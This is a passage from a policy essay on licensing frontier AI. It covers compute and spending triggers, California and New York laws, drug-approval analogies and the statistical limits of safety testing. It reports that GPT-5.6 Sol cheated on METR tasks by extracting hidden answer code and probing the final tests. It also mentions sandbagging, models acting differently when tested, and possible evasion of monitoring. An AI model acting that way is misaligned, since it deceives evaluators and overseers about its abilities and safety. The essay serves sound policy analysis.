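The ranking could help an agency decide which finished models need a deployment licence. It would be much less useful for a development licence, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer also wouldn't know its model's rank until competitors had reported theirs. And the top 10% might all be harmless one year, while a model outside the top 10% might be dangerous the next.

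Heim and Koessler complain that Hooker's essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. But they accept much of her criticism, and she would keep compute as one measure among several. The remaining dispute is whether the law should rely on a poor measure that is available to developers early or wait for a better one.

### Computation after training

A threshold based on training compute does not count inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill built around such a threshold, set at 10^26 FLOP. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which it had taught to reason through a question before answering. It did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The longer o1 reasons, the more inference compute it uses and the better it does on many tasks.

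Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think o1-mini, a small version of o1, would almost certainly have fallen outside the vetoed bill, although it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. A few months later, another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and others soon adopted the same approach.

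*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that a model below the threshold may become as capable as one above it if somebody uses enough computation when running it. Lawmakers could count that computation towards the threshold, but then whether the law covered a model would depend on how people used it. The paper suggests that adding a second threshold below 10^26 might save the approach.

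The size of the effect is uncertain. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said in October 2024 that reasoning was like a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute.

Training itself has changed too. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, partly because later stages usually used only around 1% as much compute. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put those stages at 10% to 20% of the total. The advice now looks dated, although developers still need large models. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and the generation of artificial training data. It still leaves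 out inference compute, because it covers only work done before deployment.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists another way around the threshold, distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a smaller one of similar ability. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that lawmakers can make thresholds more robust, and that thresholds are still used mainly because they make potentially dangerous models easy to spot early. That is probably right, but each fix makes compute harder to count and the count harder to check.

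### Tested abilities and official judgement

Heim and Koessler reject using tested capability as the first filter instead, even though it is a closer measure of danger. Tests come too late to determine whether a developer needs permission to train, and they take a lot of work. Failing to find an ability also doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Developers might choose convenient tests, or a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

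Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. That would be especially harmful while governments depend on the companies for most of what they know about their models. Heim and Koessler's two stages would weaken this incentive for developers above the compute threshold, who would all have to run the tests, but not for developers below it.

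Officials could fill that gap by designating models one at a time. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Act's criteria include the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a large effect on the European market. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that this power may let the Commission regulate a model that a developer has distilled to get under the threshold. Salvador would give his proposed agency a similar power.

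Under this approach, a developer may learn only after launching a model that stricter rules apply, and officials could single out a company for political reasons. Published criteria reduce that danger a little, but the test under Executive Order 14409, a federal order on frontier models, is classified.

The AI Act also lets a company whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP challenge the presumption that the model poses systemic risk and, if the challenge succeeds, avoid the extra duties. A licensing system could similarly exempt a large but harmless model from needing a licence, though the developer would first have to make its case to officials.

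### Ball and Ramakrishnan's company trigger

Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would regulate large AI developers as companies, an approach called entity-based regulation. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published their paper in July 2025. Ball worked on it before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

Some governance scholars expect the rules for counting compute to become steadily more complicated. Lawmakers would have to decide whether developers should count a training run that failed and restarted, or the computation used when a model keeps learning after release. If a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful successor below the threshold, lawmakers would also have to decide whether the law covers the successor. American states could answer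 these questions differently, so one state might cover a model that a neighbouring state does not.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal an unpublished training method, or a disloyal employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models could work together on a task that none of them could do alone. A developer might own a highly autonomous model that lacks knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker one that has that knowledge, and the risk would come from using them together.

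Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are better compared to banks than to drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. AI developers likewise have to keep watching for new attacks on models that millions of people already use. This is an argument against copying the FDA's approval of individual products too closely, although the FDA also monitors drugs after approving them.

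They also oppose Malgieri and Pasquale's approach of making the use of AI the main trigger, and give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required businesses to assess AI systems that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other services. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

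Their sample statute would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. It defines this research broadly, as work on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. The $1 billion figure is an illustration. Lawmakers could choose another figure, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

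A planned-spending test is appealing in practice because companies change more slowly than models do, and a legislator with no technical training can understand a budget. Developers can also tell before training begins whether it covers them. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what a covered company must then do. The options they describe range from publishing information to the site licences and constant inspections that nuclear plants face. A supporter of licensing could therefore adopt their test and require a licence for the whole company.

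A developer might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among several companies. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected firms as one, for example in banking and labour law. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such tricks would be particularly obvious in an industry with so few leading developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that a small firm could build a dangerous model. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule covering only the biggest spenders would miss many of the firms whose models have those abilities. They admit that "we do not have any very good answer". Lawmakers could write separate rules for a second group of companies, but only while that group stayed small. Strict controls on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries.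 The only response to this problem that they clearly endorse is a large investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They still want special rules for the leading developers, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear in those companies' models.

Their trigger solves the problem of o1-mini, since it would cover a company of OpenAI's size however little compute the company put into one model. It doesn't solve the problem of small firms, but neither does a compute threshold of 10^26, which few small firms could afford to reach. To catch a small firm's dangerous model, the government would have to know the model existed and then test or designate it.

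### What legislators have chosen

Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have used these triggers to impose duties lighter than licensing. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The act covers any developer that has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), so a developer can be covered before it finishes a model.

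California divides developers by revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every frontier developer must publish a report on its model, but the heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also defines affiliates as companies under common control, which is the usual legal way to stop a developer from splitting itself up to stay under a threshold.

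New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered models with similar or equivalent capabilities whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. This second test could have covered distilled models.

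Amendments signed in March 2026 aligned New York's definitions with California's, so the $5 million test appears to have been dropped. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* confirms that the 10^26 figure remains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the test for a large developer is now revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Both states' laws may face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of late 2025 directs agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

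Revenue is a worse measure than spending for deciding which new companies to regulate. A start-up could raise $2 billion and spend it all on training before it sold anything. It would escape the heaviest duties in California and New York, which depend on revenue, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute, which counts spending, would cover it.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a tenth of the American figure and applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The AI Act, which has been law since August 2024, lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation as technology develops.

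### When a licensed model changes

Suppose an agency licenses a model in March. In June the developer fine-tunes it on chemistry papers and connects it to a web browser and laboratory software. The agency tested the model only as it was before these changes.

A compute threshold would probably miss improvements made to a model after pre-training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and Hooker notes that search tools and longer inputs can add abilities with little or no further training. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

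A developer that needed a new licence for every change could hardly maintain its product, and even safety fixes might be delayed. Heim and Koessler suggest testing improved versions periodically and whenever they amount to a new model family. Minor variations would need no new tests. This seems reasonable, but a developer that wanted to avoid testing could make a long series of small changes and keep the old name.

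The problem is worse when one company modifies another's model, which anyone can do if the weights are open. IRMI reports that New York's definition of a frontier model includes the computing used in the original training run. A start-up that spent a few days fine-tuning a model above the computing threshold might therefore have a frontier model, though it is less clear that the law would treat the start-up as having trained it.

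Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This would apply whether or not the company called the result a new model, so the rules would not need to define that term.

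They designed this for disclosure rather than licensing. A licensing agency could require the company to get consent before each major decision, but somebody would have to judge which gains were substantial, perhaps before the developer had finished testing. A small firm that fine-tuned an open-weight model would not need the agency's consent.

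## Can a regulator tell whether a model is safe enough to license?

After a trigger determines which developers must apply, the agency must decide whether each model is safe enough to train or release. Even supporters of licensing doubt that anyone can yet do this well. *Certified Safe*, the most detailed proposal, does not list the requirements a model would have to meet.

### The conditions behind drug approval

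People who call for an "FDA for AI" assume that a method developed for medicines would also work for models. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell test that assumption in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell was also at Harvard. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI risk research, supported their work.

They begin with drug approval. A firm tests a molecule on animals, then on healthy people to check for toxicity, and then on patients to see whether it is safe and works. The FDA sees the results at roughly the same time as the firm. The firm finally submits an enormous file, which the agency uses to make its decision. Because the agency usually wants more evidence than the firm would, the firm runs more tests than it otherwise would have, and runs them the way the agency prefers.

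For licensing to work, the regulator must be able to identify the product, know which firms make it, observe the testing, and detect evasion, and the tests must measure the risk. Carpenter and Ezell examine whether frontier AI meets each of these conditions.

A drug is the same molecule in the trial as in the pharmacy, so the agency can pool the experience of thousands of patients. AI models come in many modified versions, which makes triggers hard to write and safety data hard to pool. If one company's version of a model causes an accident, a regulator may not know whether the other versions pose the same risk.

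Drug firms are easy to find, partly because they have to claim a molecule publicly to patent it. AI comes closest to meeting this condition, since everyone knows who the leading developers are and the cost of training may keep their number small. But regulators know much less about these developers than about banks. Banks have compliance departments, partly because the law requires them, and these departments turn the bank's activities into reports that officials can use. Regulators see hundreds of figures about each bank every quarter.

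The company that deploys a model may also not be the one that trained it. Suppose a start-up builds a medical chatbot on another company's model. The start-up's decisions affect how safe the chatbot is, but it may lack both the expertise and the confidential information needed to test the model properly. In medicine, doctors and the threat of lawsuits restrain how people use an approved drug. Comparable institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

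Carpenter and Ezell's most serious doubts are about the tests. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, how to measure the damage and what it can lead to, and a trial usually includes enough patients to detect it statistically. With AI, a regulator may be able to name a harm but not say how probable it is, or may not have thought of the harm at all. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, covers only the dangers the testers can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis without including a severe enough fall in house prices.

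They also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the harshest restriction whenever somebody can imagine an AI disaster that ends the world. Somebody always can, so an agency that did this would never approve anything. A sensible assessment would have to account for what people would do to stop the disaster.

AI tests are harder for a regulator to observe than drug trials. A drug firm can hardly run a clinical trial in secret, because it needs the FDA's permission to study the drug in people, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians are usually involved. An AI developer can test a model on its own computers without telling anyone, and it may not keep detailed records of the tests.

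Even the FDA has trouble getting drugmakers to finish promised studies once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008, for which the makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later the makers had fulfilled 26 of those commitments, or 31%, and had submitted another 8 for review. This is a problem for the licensing proposals, nearly all of which rely on monitoring after release to catch what the tests missed. An agency has most of its power over a firm before it approves the product. AI developers might keep their commitments better because they would need approvals often, but nobody has tried this.

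Finally, unapproved medicines are hard to sell on a large scale because insurers won't pay for them. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could probably detect the training of frontier models as long as it requires huge data centres, although a developer abroad might still escape a national regime.

They conclude that the greatest obstacles are that the rules are hard to enforce and, perhaps more important, that AI testing fits poorly with a system that relies on large samples and well-defined risks. They say this is not "an impossibility result". The conditions such a system needs may not exist yet, but better tests or changes in the industry could create them.

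### Standards for a product with no set purpose

A drug company also tells the FDA which disease its drug is meant to treat. A frontier model has no such purpose, and Guha, Lawrence and colleagues think this makes licensing standards exceptionally hard to write (*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, 2024). The same eleven researchers wrote the 2023 Stanford brief.

They draw a comparison with crash tests, in which engineers imitate common collisions. Even these tests can go wrong. Engineers long relied on dummies with male bodies, which could explain why women have been less safe than men in real crashes. But the engineers at least know that people will drive the car on a road, whereas the developer of a foundation model trains it to learn general patterns and customers find the uses later. Researchers call these models "taskless" for this reason.

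Suppose a model invents a fact in 2% of its answers. That may be fine for a novelist looking for ideas but unacceptable in a hospital. If the agency sets a single standard strict enough for the hospital, it keeps a useful writing tool off the market, but if it sets a looser one, it approves a model that some hospital will then use.

The United States already licenses some AI. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. Most do a narrow job, such as finding signs of disease in a scan, so the agency can compare their answers with known diagnoses. The FDA has begun to explore plans that let a manufacturer make limited updates without applying again. These plans don't cover changes in the setting or kind of patient, so even this more flexible approach depends on knowing what the device is for. Guha and colleagues doubt that the FDA's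 methods or timetable would suit frontier models.

Guha and colleagues also raise the problem of deciding which abilities are dangerous. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students with no scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four pathogens that might cause a pandemic and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues later found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. A model can therefore fail a test of dangerous knowledge without adding much to the danger, unless the test compares its answers with what people can already find.

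The models in that exercise are long out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on its July 2026 model family, treats all three models as having High capability in biological and chemical risk, a level that brings extra safeguards. An agency would still need to compare a model with existing sources to know how much the model adds.

The objection about purpose is weaker against proposals that deal only with catastrophe, because if a model can design a pathogen that would cause a pandemic, the customer's reason for buying it hardly matters. The objection is much stronger against an agency that must also check a general-purpose model for everyday harms before approving it, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's study recommends. Malgieri and Pasquale largely avoid the objection by proposing to license particular high-risk uses.

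### What a thousand clean tests would prove

Suppose the agency asks only whether the model will help someone make a biological weapon. Testers send the model 1,000 different requests for help, and it refuses every one.

If the model fails on a share p of such requests, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians treat a failure rate as implausible if it would make that chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3%.

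Even a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 300 failures a year if people sent the model 100,000 requests like those tested. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

Drug regulators use the same calculation for side effects not seen in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of a trial's 3,000 patients suffers heart failure, the drug might still cause it in up to one patient in 1,000. Regulators can often accept that, because each case harms one person and doctors can report it. A single harmful answer from a model about a pathogen might contribute to the deaths of millions, so the acceptable rate of such answers is far lower. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the formal argument that, for any fixed way of scoring answers and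 any limit on the number of tests, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of the requests the model will receive, and both conditions are hard to meet. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave each prompt to each model three times. They saw no failures in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs. A small number of pairs produced most of the failures, and several prompts led to a failure all three times. A tester who left out those prompts would have thought the models much safer than they were.

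Published results are often hard to fit into the formula. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. In the report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the task's complexity. An agency could not simply divide three by the number of tasks or attempts in these reports. The comparison suggests that a licensing agency would have to prescribe a reporting format, though one result per developer doesn't show how the companies usually report their tests.

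Even a random sample of requests would not show the agency how a model responds to an adversary, because an adversary does not choose requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in every 100,000 gets past the model's safeguards. A thousand random tests have a 99% chance of missing it. An attacker whose software tries 100,000 phrasings has about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and can then post it online. The unchanged model may then fail nearly every time somebody copies that phrasing.

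Most of the proposals would have the agency hire its own attackers or rely on outside experts. If skilled people spend 500 hours attacking a model without success, that is useful to know. But the result depends partly on who those people were and how much time they had, and no formula can turn it into an estimate of how often the model would fail in public use.

Tests can similarly fail to cover unforeseen uses. A model's answers to a thousand questions typed into a chatbot don't reliably show what it will do after a customer connects it to laboratory equipment. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

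### When the result depends on the scoring

An agency might do better to test what a model can do than to measure how often it misbehaves. A model that succeeds at a task even once has shown that it has the ability, but a model could still misbehave after any number of refusals. Someone still has to decide what counts as a success.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in OpenAI's new family (METR, 2026). METR finds out how long software tasks take skilled people, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

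GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored it:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
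|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

A law could require the agency to refuse a deployment licence to any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would then get its licence if cheating counted as failure, but would be illegal to release under either of the other methods. The developer would argue for the first method, and its case would be reasonable, since a model that cheats to get the answer hasn't completed the task.

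A reasonable official who worries about hacking could disagree, though, and argue that a model able to extract hidden source code has shown exactly the skill that should concern a regulator. But counting the cheating as success would credit the model with long problems it never solved. And discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The agency could set the scoring method before anyone ran the tests, which would at least stop the developer from choosing it afterwards. It would also have to set the instructions given to the model, because METR believes their exact wording affects how much a model cheats.

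Even without cheating, a model's safety score depends on what the test counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models under several definitions of failure. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers, a much higher share than GPT-OSS. The measured safety gap between the two models therefore depended on whether gibberish counted as a failure.

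METR did not regard any of its three estimates as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also placed the model below its own High threshold for AI self-improvement. So an agency could still use other evidence if one measurement failed. But some of METR's evidence came from OpenAI itself, and an official who refused a licence because of a general trend might find the decision hard to defend.

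METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Asking for evidence instead of a guarantee

Supporters of licensing can accept most of this and still want licences. An agency can grant a licence because the developer has run the required tests, let outsiders repeat them, protected the weights from theft and prepared for accidents, without promising that the model is safe. The white paper's development licence works this way.

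*Certified Safe* opens with a case that supports this argument. In 1937 an American company began selling a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and it killed more than 100 people. The first laboratory to test it for toxicity found the poison. A law requiring such a test would probably have prevented the deaths, even if officials had known little about how to judge a new drug's overall safety.

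Unlike that company, the leading AI developers already test their models for the dangers they know about. For them, a licence based on good process would mainly mean that somebody outside the developer saw the results and could say no. It might also give outsiders better access to the developer's internal systems. METR worries that further training might teach models to evade their developer's monitoring instead of behaving better, and says that testers cannot rule this out before a release without deep access to those systems. METR currently depends on the developer's goodwill for that access, whereas a licensing agency could demand it.

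People might treat the licence as proof of safety whatever the agency said about it. Guha and colleagues warn that regulation that ignores what is technically possible may be "window dressing". An agency could reduce the risk of misplaced trust by publishing what it had and hadn't checked, but developers would have an incentive to advertise the licence without the qualifications.

Many supporters of licensing want developers to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. One for a frontier model might claim that the model will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer would divide this claim into smaller ones, such as that the model lacks certain laboratory knowledge, that its safeguards stop most attempts to obtain the relevant knowledge it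 does have, and that staff would notice and block a customer who kept trying.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Officials must show that a model is dangerous to justify a stop order, but with a safety case they only have to find a serious gap in the developer's argument, and the model stays unreleased until the developer fills it. The developer can also combine different kinds of evidence, so the decision need not rest on one test score. In the METR example, the developer would have had to justify its preferred way of scoring the cheating.

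However, a safety case doesn't improve the evidence. If the claim about safeguards rests on 1,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.3%. The people who write the safety case want the model approved, so the agency needs staff who can spot what they left out.

Safety cases are also difficult to apply to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) uses a standard definition, that a safety case shows a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", but a model built for no particular task has neither. A developer that accepted a narrower release would find its case easier to prove. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that older industries could rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which AI lacks. Its templates for the kinds of claim and evidence a developer might use should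 make safety cases easier to compare, but an agency would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

### Broad principles first, specific rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends, roughly, that an agency start without a list of requirements if nobody can yet write a good one. Four of the five authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the fifth at RAND, and Anderljung had led the 2023 white paper.

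A principle might require developers to reduce the risks from their models to an acceptable level, while a rule might require them to test for dangerous abilities by following a particular protocol. Rules make it clearer to developers what the law requires and whether they have complied, and they are easier and cheaper for regulators to enforce. But rules go out of date sooner than principles, and they encourage companies to comply superficially.

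Schuett and colleagues would have regulators begin mostly with principles and supervise developers closely. Developers might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new model, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. As good practices emerged and regulators gained expertise, the requirements would become more specific.

Schuett and colleagues reach this view by considering nine safety practices one at a time. Regulators can already specify what information a developer must report about its model, but they should be much vaguer about how to prevent misuse, because the best methods keep changing. Developers have mostly taught models to refuse harmful requests by training them on people's ratings of their answers, but Schuett and colleagues cite research suggesting that altering how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better. If a rule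 had prescribed the older method, developers would have had less reason to look for a new one. A standards body could instead set a goal, such as a certain level of resistance to prompts designed to get around the safeguards.

The recommendation depends on several assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list, such as that the few companies at the frontier are rich enough to cope with uncertain rules. If such assumptions turn out to be wrong, they say, more specific rules might be better from the start. American nuclear regulation began with specific rules written by experts inside the government, and regulators later modified them with a more principle-based approach.

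Licensing depends most on the assumption that officials can judge a company's safety practices more easily than they can specify them. This is plausible for practices such as security, where an inspector may notice an unlocked door without being able to design a better building. It is less plausible for the final decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An official needs some idea of how large that risk is, and Schuett and colleagues themselves say that the field is "still far from a rigorous science of evaluations".

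Vague principles are also harder on a licence applicant than on a company facing a fine, which can keep selling its product while it contests the fine. If the agency finds a model not "safe and secure", the developer must keep it off the market, perhaps without knowing what would have satisfied the agency. Schuett and colleagues don't say whether the regulator would have to approve the safety case before release. If the developer only had to submit one, their scheme would be closer to disclosure than to licensing.

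Carpenter and Ezell also favour learning over time, but they look to lighter regulation, such as registration and incident reporting, for many of the lessons. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. A 1906 American law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not block new drugs in advance. Congress added a review before sale only after the poisonings of 1937. In the meantime, researchers were improving the statistics and clinical trials needed for good decisions. Guha and colleagues suggest that, before introducing any licences, regulators start with "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under official supervision.

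Drug regulators eventually learned which early measurements could substitute for the outcomes they cared about. They now approve some cancer drugs because tumours shrink, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. AI regulators might one day learn from incident reports which test scores predict real harm, but they would have few catastrophic incidents to study. Carpenter and Ezell see the lack of well-established warning signs as a central reason why drug-style approval suits AI poorly.

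They also admit that gradual learning has a serious drawback, because the worst harms might come first and be hard to recover from. Congress strengthened drug law after a poisoning killed about a hundred people, but some supporters of licensing think the first AI disaster could be far larger, so they want to act before the tests are good.

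## Can licensing be enforced as training gets cheaper?

Even an agency with perfect tests would miss a dangerous model whose developer never applied for a licence, and every year more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, made this objection in their June 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published on their site AI as Normal Technology.

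### The 2023 argument and its evidence

Kapoor and Narayanan also think licensing would concentrate the market, but their argument about enforcement stands on its own:

- A licensing law does not stop malicious actors, who can ignore it and train a model anyway.
- The government therefore has to detect unlicensed training. The usual proposal is to make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power.
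- The cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, and the know-how is already widespread. To keep catching unlicensed developers, the government would need ever more intrusive surveillance and an unprecedented level of international cooperation.
- Eventually too many people can afford the training for anyone to police them. Licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time".

The first of their two examples of falling costs was that training an image classifier to a fixed standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports what appears to be the same result as a 97.7% fall in the compute required. If so, the 44-fold figure leaves out the falling price of chips, and the saving in dollars was larger. A 44-fold improvement over seven years is about 1.7 times a year, which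 is slow compared with recent language models.

The other example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models. Its developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, and Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip per hour, training would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, so their estimate assumes a price near the bottom of the range. A good model was therefore cheap to train in 2023, but Falcon was far from the frontier, where training was still expensive. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only about 6 × 10^23 operations, around 3% of the usual estimate for GPT-4.

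Since then, the evidence has mostly supported them on cost. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one capability score. The original GPT-4 scored 126 and used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2025, scored 146 with about a fifth as much compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released the next month, scored 148 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, has about the same score, but Epoch's speculative estimate of its compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5, which used about a seventeenth of that amount.

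Kapoor and Narayanan have shortened their estimate of how long restrictions would delay wide access to a new ability. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they expect a delay of a few months at most, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They think real enforcement would require licences, limits on open-weight models and even limits on who can use capable models online. But they regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure, and they accept that testing before release could give defenders more time if done well. Kapoor is now a senior fellow at Mozilla, which makes open-source software.

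Their two estimates measure different delays. The 2023 estimate of a few years was the time until too many developers could afford to train a dangerous model themselves. The 2026 estimate of a few months is the time until one company publishes a comparable model for anyone to download. A government can prevent a company within its jurisdiction from publishing a model, but it can't stop training from getting cheaper.

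### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

If training methods become r times as efficient each year, a model that takes C FLOP to train today will take C/r^t FLOP to match in t years. If efficiency triples each year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. If it grows sixfold each year, that falls to about 4.6 × 10^23. The table applies several rates to Heim and Koessler's estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $70 million. Its last column also assumes that a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, which Pilz and colleagues give as the past trend for AI chips.

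| Improvement in methods per year | Compute needed after three years | Cost at today's chip prices | Cost with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | $8.8 million | $3.1 million |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | $320,000 | $115,000 |
| 10 times | 10^23 FLOP | $70,000 | $25,000 |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 FLOP | $560 | $200 |

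These prices cover only the final training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and experiments, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final runs account for a minority of what companies spend on research compute. An imitator could probably skip many of the experiments, because it would already know the task was possible and roughly how to do it.

The rate of improvement is poorly known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it at 2 to 6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives about 3, though it measures the cost of using models, not of training them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the answer lies between 2 and 50. Its author warns that the guess could change from day to day. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and models soon do too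 well on any one test for it to remain a useful measure of progress, so researchers often fit a trend to a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that careless use of such data could produce an estimate of 5^12, or 244 million, times a year.

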